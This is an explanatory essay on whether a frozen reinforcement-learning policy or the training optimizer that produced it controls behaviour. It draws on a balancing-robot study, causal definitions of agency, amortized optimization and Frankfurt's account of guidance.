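# Whether control belongs to a trained policy or to the optimizer that trained it

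## What a trained policy is and what is being asked about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning for walking robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind AI assistants. The result is a policy, which is a mapping from what a system observes (sometimes including its history) to actions or probabilities of actions. Usually the training then stops and the policy runs unchanged. People disagree about whether a fixed policy controls what it does or whether all the controlling happened during training.

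Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a policy to drive a two-wheeled robot to a target, steer it around obstacles and keep it upright, all with the same two motors. The robot falls over when left alone. The policy's observations come from a motion sensor, a laser scanner and a radio positioning system, and its actions are the torques for the left and right wheels. A neural network computes the torques from the observations. Its parameters, or weights, are a long list of numbers that determine which torques follow from which readings. The whole policy takes up less than 8 MB and runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

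### How training sets the weights

Nobody wrote those numbers by hand. Huang and colleagues put a simulated copy of the robot into simulated rooms and computed a reward at every step. Reward is the number that the training process uses to decide how to change a policy's parameters. Theirs had this form:

```
reward = β × balance + (1 − β) × navigation + safety
β      = 2 × |lean angle in radians| / π, capped at 1
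```

When the robot stands straight, β is zero and progress towards the target counts in full. At a lean of 45 degrees, balance and navigation count equally.

A score like this does not specify which torque would have been right. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) contrasts it with the feedback used to train an image classifier, which is the correct label for each picture. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward and the world's next state, which depends partly on the action just taken. An action can earn no reward now and still be necessary for a high score later.

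The optimizer is the training procedure, usually gradient descent, that searches for weights that score well on a training objective. Gradient descent estimates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would improve the objective, and by how much. It then moves all the weights a short step in the improving direction, gathers new experience with the changed policy, and repeats. In many reinforcement-learning methods, the estimate comes from a policy-gradient formula, which roughly makes an action more probable when better-than-expected reward followed it. The training process consists of the optimizer, the reward, the environment and the experience the optimizer learns from.

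Small changes to that process can greatly affect how the policy performs. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with the same observations and actions, but with a version of β that depended on recent navigation progress instead of the robot's current lean. In simulated tests, that policy ran out of time in every episode, while the one trained with the lean-dependent β reached the target in 98% of runs on a fixed map and 95% on a harder one.

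Then they stopped training, copied the network onto a physical robot and ran it "without policy updates or online adaptation". This is a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change. Run time is the period when the policy acts, as opposed to the period when its parameters are set. The robot succeeded in about 95% of trials. No component on the robot computes β or anything else in the reward formula, which was used only in the simulator. Besides the network, the robot runs code that prepares the sensor readings, converts the network's outputs into motor commands and clips unsafe ones.

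### What freezing stops

"Frozen" suggests something inert, which is misleading. Three things change in a system like this, at very different speeds, and it helps to write them down separately:

```
action(t)   = policy( observation(t), memory(t); weights )
memory(t+1) = update( observation(t), memory(t); weights )
world(t+1)  = physics( world(t), action(t) )
```

The world's state changes fastest. The robot's lean differs from one instant to the next, partly because of what the wheels have just done. The memory changes more slowly, or at least can hold on to things for longer. Huang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, which carries a set of internal numbers from each step to the next, so two identical sensor readings can lead to different torques if different things came before them. The weights are the slowest to change. They changed only during training, over many rounds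 of experience, and have no time index in the equations. Freezing the network fixes only these weights, while its internal activations and memory keep changing for as long as it runs.

The same picture fits language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, describe such a model as a policy whose behaviour experience can change through either the weights or the context, the text the model is currently given. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model through 109 tasks in four environments. With no carried-over experience, it solved 28.8% on average. Adding records of earlier attempts to its context, with the weights unchanged, raised that to 49.4%. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. This is one fairly small model, and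 the tasks within each environment had a lot in common, which makes records of earlier attempts more useful. Still, most of the improvement came from changing the context, which remains possible when the weights are frozen.

A memory can also sit outside the network. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) paired frozen language models with an external store of written rules distilled from past episodes. For one of the models, single-attempt success rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the only feedback was whether each episode had succeeded or failed. They work for a company that makes such memory systems, so the size of the gain deserves some caution. They also say, less contentiously, that developers ordinarily fix a model's weights at deployment and update them infrequently, if at all.

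Mirtaheri and colleagues note, however, that some recent systems keep applying reinforcement learning after deployment. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers a range of methods that write new information into a model's parameters while it is in use. One of them updates part of the network within a single stretch of text, so that these "fast weights" do the job that memory does in the robot. In a case like that, the distinction between memory and weights is partly a matter of labeling. The dispute about control is sharpest where the distinction is clear, as it is with the robot, and the rival views are mostly about frozen policies.

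### The puzzle

Suppose somebody bumps into the robot in a corridor, some time after training ended on other hardware. The lean reading jumps, the network puts out a different pair of torques, the wheels drive back under the falling body, and the robot straightens up. A gentler bump would have produced smaller torques. Only the policy is adjusting the wheels to the bump, since the optimizer is not running and no reward arrives.

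But training fixed the torques for every possible sequence of readings when it fixed the weights. Anyone with a copy of the file could feed in the readings from the corridor and compute what the robot would do, before or after the bump. The weights have their values because an optimizer tried things in simulation during training and corrected for what went wrong. On this account, the adjusting was over before the robot reached the corridor, and there the robot only carried out responses that training had already fixed.

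Both descriptions are accurate as far as the mechanics go. The disagreement is over which adjusting counts.

Here, "settled in advance" means that training fixes a function, while the world supplies its inputs as they come. (If the policy has an element of chance, training fixes the probabilities and not the draws.) The robot's movements can therefore vary with what happens around it. Nor did any person or program work out every response beforehand. The simulator took the robot through a limited number of situations. For all the others, the weights determine the output, but nothing computes it until the situation comes up. So the rule existed in advance, but most of its particular answers did not, at least not in written-down form. How much that difference matters is part of the argument.

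A test with a walking robot shows how hard it is to separate a policy's contribution from that of its training. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes two policies, one trained in a simulator with constant friction between foot and floor and the other with friction that varied. The robot then walked under each policy on a real wet vinyl sheet, a stand-in for ice. It fell in three of ten trials under the constant-friction policy and in none of ten under the other. (With so few trials, all three falls would occur under the first policy about one time in ten even if both policies were equally likely to slip.) Taken at face value, the result supports assigning control to either the optimizer or the policy. The two policies differed in their training, but the simulator played no part on the wet sheet, where each step depended on how the policy responded to its current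 readings.

### Control in a thin sense

Whether a frozen policy "controls" its behaviour depends on what "control" means. Here it means bringing behaviour towards a result by adjusting it to circumstances. Philosophers already recognise a similarly modest kind of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* repeats Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and the movements are directed at getting it from one place to another. Frankfurt's related term "guidance" refers to a system's own regulation of its movements while they are under way. The entry places the spider's sort of goal-directed activity well below intentional action, and further still below the autonomous action of a self-conscious person.

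For that reason, the question of control can be answered without considering consciousness. We can grant that a spider steers its legs without deciding whether there is anything it is like to be a spider. People also do much of their driving without conscious deliberation, and nobody concludes that their cars are out of control. Learning whether the two-wheeled robot has experiences would not help settle whether the policy or the training process did the relevant adjusting.

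Moral responsibility is a further question, because it requires much more than control. A spider controls its legs, but it would be silly to blame it for where it walks. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada asks whether a system built on reinforcement learning could be responsible for what it does, meaning that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

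"Agency" is a worse word than "control" here, because even some undemanding accounts of agency include conditions unrelated to the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a notion of minimal agency that requires no mental representation and that bacteria satisfy. But it does require metabolic self-maintenance, so every robot fails it, whether its policy is frozen or it keeps learning for its whole working life.

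Computer scientists normally call systems that run on reinforcement-learning algorithms "agents", as Butlin (2023) observes in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. In textbooks, the agent is the part that both learns and chooses. Freezing a policy removes the learning, so it is unclear whether the term still fits. Engineers in other fields call the same component a controller, and some alignment researchers would rather stop calling policies agents at all. These naming conventions can't settle whether something is an agent or a controller. Butlin does hold that trained systems are still agents after they stop learning, but bases this on how their outputs come about, and also sets out the rival approach, on which a system that has lost the capacity to learn is no longer an agent.

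### Four answers, and where they part

The main positions, in a sentence each:

- Control belongs to the training process, because that is where behaviour got adjusted to its results, and the policy is amortized control, a cheap stored mapping left over from costly optimization.
- Control belongs to the policy while it acts, because at run time the policy is what registers a disturbance and corrects for it.
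- A policy controls only if it searches among options at run time, comparing possible actions by what they would lead to; otherwise it has good reflexes and nothing more.
- The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since the policy alone, the policy with its memory and the policy with its training process can each get a different verdict.

The first of these is probably the least intuitive, but a thermostat illustrates it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine rewiring a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They argue that most trained policies are like this thermostat. If actions began to affect the world in a new way, retraining would produce a different policy, but the frozen one would not change.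 So on their definition the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally is not. They are defining agency rather than control, but the same reasoning extends easily to control.

Some of these disagreements are matters of principle. No experiment on the robot will settle whether a history of design or training takes control away from a system or is irrelevant to what it is doing now. Other disagreements are at least partly empirical. "Playback" is a fair description if frozen policies can cope only with disturbances much like those in training, but a strained one if they can identify an unfamiliar change in their own body or surroundings and compensate for it with no change to the weights. The search requirement cannot be applied to a particular policy until somebody has looked inside it to find out whether it plans ahead, because its outward behaviour may not reveal that.

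Another question is whose objective the behaviour serves. The two-wheeled robot still has to trade progress against balance every time it leans, but it now does so without the formula that set the trade-off during training. The objective might belong to the researchers who wrote the formula, to the optimizer that searched for weights scoring well on it, or to the policy itself. Someone who thinks the policy controls the wheels could still give any of these three answers.

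## The view that control belongs to the training process

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition is meant to separate systems that act for reasons from systems whose outputs merely happen to suit some outcome, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size in a wider pipe. The definition is a good starting point for the view that control belongs to training, because it provides a test that one could in principle run, and frozen policies mostly fail it.

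The two-wheeled robot's policy is the rule that determines its torques from its sensor readings. The robot changes its torques whenever its lean changes, but the rule stays the same, so its policy does not change.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues give a small example. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse chooses without seeing it. It can get the cheese by landing where it meant to, or by slipping and being lucky:

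```
going right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
going left:   0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
```

Training, if it works, produces a mouse that goes right. Suppose somebody freezes this policy and moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten. The mouse still goes right, but now succeeds only 30% of the time, while a retrained mouse goes left and gets back to 70%. The same happens if the ice is instead made so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. With both changes at once, going right is best again.

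| Cheese is usually on the | Chance of slipping | Frozen mouse (goes right) | Retrained mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.25 | 70% | 70%, going right |
| left | 0.25 | 30% | 70%, going left |
| right | 0.75 | 30% | 70%, going left |
| left | 0.75 | 70% | 70%, going right |

In the last row, the frozen mouse does as well as the retrained one only because the two changes cancel out, so its success there is like the rock's.

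The example has two kinds of variables. Object-level variables describe what happens in a round: which way the mouse goes, where it lands and whether it eats. Mechanism variables are the rules that connect them: the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping on the ice and the odds on where the cheese is. An object-level intervention changes one round after learning has settled, such as by lifting the mouse onto the left square. The mouse can't adapt its rule to that, because it learns only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention changes the chance of slipping or the odds on the cheese in every round, so a mouse that learns can change its rule. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter has to intervene on a mechanism, wait for learning to settle again, and compare the old rule with the new one.

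A change in the rule is not quite enough, because a rule might change for no purpose. Kenton and colleagues therefore add two checks. In the first, the experimenter makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. If its rule still changes with the odds on the cheese, the change can't be for the sake of the choice's effects. In the second, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse lands. A mouse that is seeking cheese will then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. From results like these, their algorithms identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms are correct under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every mechanism intervention, which real training only approximates.

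### Why frozen policies fail the test

The mouse in the original example keeps learning, and freezing its policy would remove what the test detects. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The payout rule affects the reward in round one, and that reward affects the program's policy in round two. When they combine the rounds into a single diagram, this path becomes one arrow from the payout rule to the policy. That arrow, which marks the program as an agent, is shorthand for learning, so it has nothing to represent once the policy is frozen.

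So they count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the learned policy. Exceptions could include policies with a memory that lets them change strategy at run time. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard this as an insight. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

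Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build a similar requirement into a later version of the framework. They point out that anything counts as a rational agent if we may assign it a constant utility, because every outcome is then equally good for it, and even the rock does as well as it could. They reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A policy that stays the same whatever happens to the ice and the cheese can't qualify. They don't claim that this captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

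Actor-critic training, a common method, gives the view some further support. The actor is the policy that chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues analyse a one-step version and find that a change in how actions affect the world changes the critic's best rule, but not the actor's if the critic is held fixed. The actor adapts only after the critic's ratings change. A robot or game-playing program needs only the actor to choose its actions, so engineers can leave the critic out at deployment. In that case, the deployed part never responded directly to the consequences of its actions, even during training.

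The actor and critic together pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues draw a coarser diagram that shows the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues add the missing argument that this simplification is legitimate. If Jørgensen and colleagues are right, freezing the actor and discarding the critic breaks up the agent that was pursuing the reward.

Engineers face the mouse's predicament when a deployed system's environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes their options. They can retrain from scratch, start a new round of training from the old model, or let the system adapt while it works. Retraining may require enough data from the changed environment and a decision about how large a drop in performance should trigger it. It also isn't always possible to take a robot offline.

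*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, separates the adaptability of a learning method from the adaptability of the policy it produces. Under this distinction, success after full retraining is not evidence that the original policy was adaptable. Likewise, under the causal definition, the mouse's recovery from 30% to 70% is due to the retraining.

Some of the same researchers later took a softer position. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list reinforcement-learning policies among goal-directed agents, along with bacteria and football teams. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A person can put on a coat when it gets cold, while a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. Following Dennett, they distinguish adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They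 also suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how effectively, and to which changes. A typical frozen policy would presumably score low on these measures, but above zero. Training could still do most of the adapting on this view, but the flat claim that the policy isn't an agent becomes harder to defend.

### Amortized optimization

Frozen policies mostly don't do what the causal test identifies, and the idea of amortization describes what they do instead. In accounting, amortizing a cost means spreading it over many years or uses. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) applied the word to inference, which is working out the likely causes of what one has observed. Its algorithms do computation at the start so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied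 the idea to the study of human reasoning.

Anyone with many similar problems to solve has a choice between two procedures:

```
direct:     for each case x, find
              θ*(x) = the θ that maximises score(θ, x)

amortized:  once, in advance, find
              φ* = the φ that maximises the average, over training cases x,
                   of score( f(x; φ), x )
            then, for each new case x, use
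              f(x; φ*)
```

Here θ is a solution to a single case, such as the best torque for a given lean. The function f, with parameters φ, takes a case and returns a solution. Direct optimization runs a new search for every case. Amortized optimization runs one long search over values of φ, adjusting φ to raise the average quality of f's solutions across many training cases. After that, each new case requires only one evaluation of f.

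Suppose, for illustration, that a direct search takes 100 units of computation per case, training takes a million units, and evaluating the trained function takes 1 unit per case. After about 10,100 cases, the trained function has saved as much computation as its training used. A robot that picks 50 actions a second reaches that point in under four minutes. Amos (2022) reports in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortized methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than optimizing without amortization.

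Language-model developers face the same trade-off. If they have a program that scores answers, they can have a model write 100 answers to every question and keep the best one, or train the model against the scores until a single answer tends to be good.

Amortization is faster but usually gives somewhat worse answers, because one φ has to serve every case. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) uses the term "amortization gap" for the difference in quality between a learned mapping's answer and the one full optimization would have found for the same case.

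Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, used this distinction to sort reinforcement-learning algorithms. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, first turn reward maximization into a problem of inference. They introduce an imaginary observation, "this step was optimal", and make it more probable the higher the reward. Choosing well then amounts to inferring which actions one would have taken, given that every step was optimal. A program can carry out this inference afresh in each situation, which they call iterative, or learn a function that goes straight from situations to actions. Their two objectives have the same shape as the formulas above, with expected reward as the score plus a bonus for keeping actions varied. They also ask whether an algorithm works out a policy or a plan, a whole sequence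 of actions:

| | Policy | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Iterative** | some methods from control theory, which fit a policy to the current state | planning algorithms that search through action sequences |
| **Amortised** | standard model-free learning, including policy gradients and Q-learning | almost nothing so far |

Model-based methods use a model of how the world will respond to compare possible futures, while model-free methods learn what to do without one. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge's doctoral thesis, says that model-free methods match amortised inference and model-based methods match iterative inference fairly closely, though not perfectly. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) also treats several model-based planning algorithms as iterative inference.

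Millidge later called the iterative kind "direct optimization." *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a summary of that later work, recommends treating direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum, because sophisticated systems seem to mix them. For example, Millidge and colleagues propose that a program might start from the amortized policy's suggestion and refine it for the present state when the suggestion is likely to be poor.

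The two-wheeled robot is near the amortized end. Its designers put nothing on board that compares possible torques. (Whether training can produce a network that searches internally, a mesa-optimizer, is a further question.)

More recent work has stretched the concept in a way that matters here. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, a paper that shares its title with the one from 2018, are interested in amortizing learning itself. Their example is predicting how objects move on different planets. Starting from nothing on each planet would be wasteful, since the laws of motion are the same everywhere and only the strength of gravity differs. A system could learn the laws once and then estimate gravity from a few observations. In simplified form:

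```
one task:      find the θ that minimises the loss on this task's data

across tasks:  find the φ and γ that minimise the average loss, over many tasks, of
                 f( x, g(task data; φ); γ )
```

The function g summarizes data from a new task, and f uses the summary to answer a query x. In ordinary training on a single task, gradient descent serves as g, and Mittal and colleagues list nothing as amortized. Developers can instead train g, f or both, which the paper calls parametric, implicit and explicit amortization, respectively. Implicit amortization includes in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

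A frozen network can store responses to situations, as the robot's network does. A network trained across many tasks can also store a way of adjusting to a new task, so its behaviour may change with the task while its weights stay fixed. "Amortized" therefore doesn't mean "unable to adapt", though the mouse example may suggest that it does. However, Mittal and colleagues report that most existing methods struggle when a new task comes with a lot of data, often because the context can hold only a limited amount. They also note that the division between f and g is partly conventional, since anything g computes could be moved into f. This makes it difficult to assign adapting to one component and acting to the other.

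### What selection can do that the selected system can't

Amortization explains how a policy can manage without optimizing at run time. In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023) argues for the stronger claim that intelligent systems can't optimize everything they do, while the processes that select them can. "Consequentialism" here means choosing actions by evaluating their consequences, not the moral theory of that name.

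The argument depends on a distinction between partial and total optimization. Someone who searches for a good chess move or plans a trip is optimizing for a particular task. A total optimizer would choose every single thing it did, including when to eat and sleep, by its expected effect on some fixed final goal. DragonGod thinks that in the real world this is computationally out of reach for any system. Yet evolution selects for reproductive success across everything an animal does, and gradient descent selects in the same wholesale way for a good score on the training objective. These outer processes have several advantages:

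- They have more compute. Developers often spend orders of magnitude more on training a model than on running it, and they want the finished model to be cheap to run. Evolution has the combined resources of whole populations over many generations.
- They have more time. A robot must act within a fraction of a second, while a training run can last for months.
- Their problem is easier. A system that chooses by consequences has to predict them. Selection can let things happen and use the actual result.

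A person who cared only about reproductive success would have to predict how stubbing a toe might affect the number of descendants they eventually had, which is hopeless. Evolution selected among creatures according to how they actually fared, without any such prediction, and the survivors' descendants avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. DragonGod concludes that much of the work of consequentialism "happens in the outer selection process that produced a system".

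The advantages in compute and time depend on how people use a system, and they have shrunk in some cases. The post compares trillions of training tokens (pieces of words) with a few thousand in a language model's context. Contexts have since grown much longer, and language-model agents can now work on one task for hours. The point about actual consequences holds up better, because chaos limits prediction however much computing power is available. A drawback the post doesn't discuss is that these consequences come from the training environment, which for the mouse was a set of rounds with the cheese mostly on the right, and for the robot was a simulator.

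DragonGod describes the post as thinking out loud, makes an exception for simple environments such as chess, and concedes that the conclusion is less true of humans, who have left the environment that evolution adapted them to. Readers also doubted that "work" was the right thing to measure. DragonGod had been thinking of work in bits of selection. If one organism in 2ⁿ survives to reproduce, that counts as n bits, so a child mortality of 50% yields one bit per generation. A generous count in the comments reached 75 bits per generation, which a programmer could exceed a thousandfold by writing 1,000 lines of code in a day. Someone replied that evolution's bits are of higher quality because they come from testing a complex organism in a complex environment. Another commenter objected that counting work rewards waste, and said we should instead measure how much optimization a process achieves.

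### The premise about adaptation

Suppose all this is right, and training did nearly all of the optimizing. It still takes a further step to get from there to the claim about control:

1. An optimizer set the policy's weights before run time.
2. Nothing revises the weights at run time.
3. Therefore the control lies with the training process and not with the policy.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. They are about when the optimizing took place, but control in the thin sense means adjusting to circumstances, which a system can do without optimizing anything. The argument also needs the premise that adjusting counts as control only if the rule for choosing actions itself changes in response to a change in how actions affect results.

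This premise has considerable merit because it excludes the rock and identifies a real limitation of frozen policies. If somebody swaps the robot's motor wires so that every torque acts in reverse, the network still responds to a lean with the torque that used to drive the wheels back under the body. The wheels now go the other way, and the robot falls faster than it would have with the motors off. The robot's memory might enable it to detect the reversal and compensate, but that would have to be shown. A defender of the premise can say that the policy was only ever producing the outputs that had corrected falls in the simulator, not correcting falls as such.

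An experienced driver learns almost nothing on her way to work, so her optimization is in the past, like the robot's, but it would be odd to say that her driving lessons are steering the car. The defender can reply that she would drive differently, however clumsily, if someone told her that the steering was reversed. Kenton and colleagues say the same about people in general, who usually adapt once somebody informs them of a change. The driver differs from the robot because she can still change her rule. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise about adaptation, and the date of the optimization adds nothing to it.

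The mouse example makes this premise look stronger than it is, because the mouse chooses blind. If it can see the cheese before it moves, training will give it the rule "go towards the cheese", which succeeds whenever the mouse doesn't slip, or 75% of the time. If somebody then moves the cheese to the left nine times in ten, the frozen mouse still succeeds 75% of the time, because it now sees and responds to what used to be a change in how the world works. But if the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the frozen mouse succeeds only 25% of the time, while a retrained mouse would head away from the cheese and succeed 75% of the time. So the seeing mouse fails the causal test just as the blind one does, although it adjusts its movements to the cheese in every round. That adjustment seems to count as control in the thin sense. The same goes for the robot that somebody bumps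 in a corridor.

The classification by Millidge and colleagues has a nearly empty category for amortized plans, which would map a situation to a whole sequence of actions. They compare this to the fixed action patterns of animals. If a robot ran such a sequence without checking its sensors, "playback" would be the right word for it. An amortized policy also comes from earlier optimization, but it takes a new sensor reading before each action, so it can respond to a bump and the robot running the plan can't. Since both are equally amortized, amortization can't settle whether the policy or the optimizer is in control.

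The view also has a problem with timing, because training adapts only to the mechanisms in place while it runs. If somebody moves the blind mouse's cheese after training has ended and nobody restarts it, success stays at 30%, and the training process has adapted no more than the policy has. Success returns to 70% only if someone notices the drop, thinks it large enough to matter and runs the optimizer again. For changes after deployment, the system that adapts therefore includes the people around the optimizer. If nobody is going to retrain, the view can claim only that the policy would have been different had the world been different during training. That is a good explanation of why the policy has the rule it has, but it is much less clearly a case of controlling what happens in the corridor. Critics reply that an optimizer that is no longer running can't guide anything.

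A defender could adopt the weaker premise that changing a rule and varying one's actions under a rule are two kinds of control. On that premise, training had the first kind, which most frozen policies lack. But the robot still has the second kind whenever it catches itself, so the weaker premise doesn't support the conclusion that the policy controls nothing.

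## The view that control belongs to the policy while it acts

On the rival view, varying one's actions under a fixed rule is control in the ordinary sense, the sense in which a driver controls a car, though it may sound like a lesser kind because training produced the rule. Harry Frankfurt, who came up with the spider example, gave the main argument for something like this view in *The Problem of Action* (1978), a paper about people and animals.

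Most philosophers at the time followed Donald Davidson, who defined actions by their causes. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a matching belief, cause it in the right way. "In the right way" is hard to define. In Davidson's example, a climber holding his friend on a rope forms the intention to let go. The thought horrifies him so much that he trembles and loses his grip. His intention caused the fall, but he didn't drop his friend intentionally.

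Frankfurt thought that philosophers had focused on what came before a movement when they should have looked at the movement itself. What mattered to him was that the climber had no control over his hand while it was slipping. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes his central claim that whether movements are under a person's guidance "is not a matter of their antecedents". A set of lecture slides, *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, adds his objection that if only their causes differ, actions and mere happenings "do not differ essentially in themselves at all". The same objection can be made to the view that control belongs to training. That view places control in events that ended before the robot reached the corridor, so nothing about the recovery itself makes it controlled.

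Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when it is open to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, and those adjustments come from a mechanism independent of whatever explains the interference. The robot meets this condition. The bump explains why it leans, but not why the wheels then drive back under the body, since the same bump would topple the robot if the motors were off. Any explanation of the recovery has to include the network.

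Purposive behaviour is not always action. A person's pupils adjust to the light, but the person doesn't guide them. For Frankfurt, action also requires that the agent do the guiding, not some mechanism in the agent's body. He did not require much of an agent. According to *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, another set of slides, he held that an account of action can't rely on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders". The robot might still not be an agent, but control in the thin sense requires only the independent mechanism, which on the robot is the policy.

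### What readiness means for a fixed mapping

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt says the car is still under the driver's guidance because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

Di Nucci suggests that the capacity to intervene consists of dispositions, and on this reading a frozen network can be "prepared" even if it has no states of mind. A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, as a vase can be fragile and never break. Dispositions are also compatible with determinism, so a network can have them even though its weights settle in advance what it would do. While the robot stands undisturbed, it is prepared in the sense that its weights already determine suitable outputs for readings that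 haven't come, such as one pair of torques for a lean of five degrees and another for a lean of ten.

Control also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how reliably it appears in the right conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions it appears in. A robot might catch itself after almost every gentle push on a flat floor but fail to do so on a ramp. Engineers can measure robustness by pushing the robot harder, or in more unusual places, until it falls.

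*Agentially Controlled Action*, a philosophy paper, objects that being ready to intervene isn't enough for control. You can take over your breathing, but usually your brainstem regulates it. If the ability to step in were enough, every breath would be your action, even when you're asleep. On the paper's account, the coasting driver is in control because she is attending to the car's speed and direction, and this attention is a series of small exertions. If she closed her eyes or became absorbed in other thoughts, she would no longer be in control, even if she could still grab the wheel.

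This seems right about the driver, but it gives little reason to deny that the frozen policy has control. The network takes in readings and computes torques at every step, even when hardly any torque is needed, so it resembles the attentive driver more than the daydreaming one. The paper also grants that passive breathing is flexibly controlled and goal-directed. It denies only that the control belongs to the person rather than the brainstem. Both are present when the breath happens, and evolution, which shaped the brainstem, isn't a candidate for the controller.

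### A controller with one number in it

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. Steam engines had to turn at a steady rate, but attaching another loom slowed them down. A worker could have stood by the valve and let in more steam whenever the engine slowed, though perhaps not quickly enough. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) describes the Watt governor, a device that adjusted the valve instead. The engine spins a spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and narrow the steam valve through a linkage. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

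The centrifugal governor doesn't learn. Its designer chose its dimensions, which fix how far the valve moves at a given engine speed. Engineers still call it the controller because it closes the loop while the engine runs. The engine's speed moves the arms, the arms move the valve, and the valve changes the speed. An engineer may guess a controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it responds, or calculate them or leave them to an optimizer. In each case, the controller is the device that closes the loop.

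A small example shows what such a device contributes. Let x be an error, such as the robot's lean in arbitrary units. Left alone it grows by 20% a step, because a leaning robot tips further. The controller reads x and applies a correction u:

```
next x = 1.2 × x + u      how the world behaves
u      = −0.7 × x         the stored rule

together:  next x = 0.5 × x
```

A gust of wind makes the error 8. The rule produces corrections of −5.6, −2.8 and −1.4, which shrink the error to 4, 2 and 1. Without them, the error would grow to 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8.

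Now suppose that the world changes, perhaps because somebody has put a heavy box on top of the robot, and errors grow faster than they did in training. The stored rule stays the same. Starting from 8 again, the next three errors are:

| Growth factor | No correction | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.6, 11.5, 13.8 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 1.5 | 12, 18, 27 | 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 |
| 1.8 | 14.4, 25.9, 46.7 | 8.8, 9.7, 10.6 |

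At 1.8, errors grow by 10% each step despite the rule. Retraining would produce something like u = −1.3x, which halves the error each step, as before.

Someone who assigns control to the training process can fairly say that −0.7 suits only some worlds but the rule stays at −0.7 in every world, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. When the number does suit the world, that is because of how somebody or something chose it.

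Someone who assigns control to the policy can point to the top row. The error ends at 1 in one case and 13.8 in the other, and the only difference is whether the rule is running. The optimizer is absent from both. The bottom row shows that the controller has a limited range (this one stops working at a growth factor of 1.7), but it can still have control within that range, just as a driver who skids on black ice was steering on the dry road beforehand. The middle row is awkward for the training view because the frozen rule copes with a change in how the world works.

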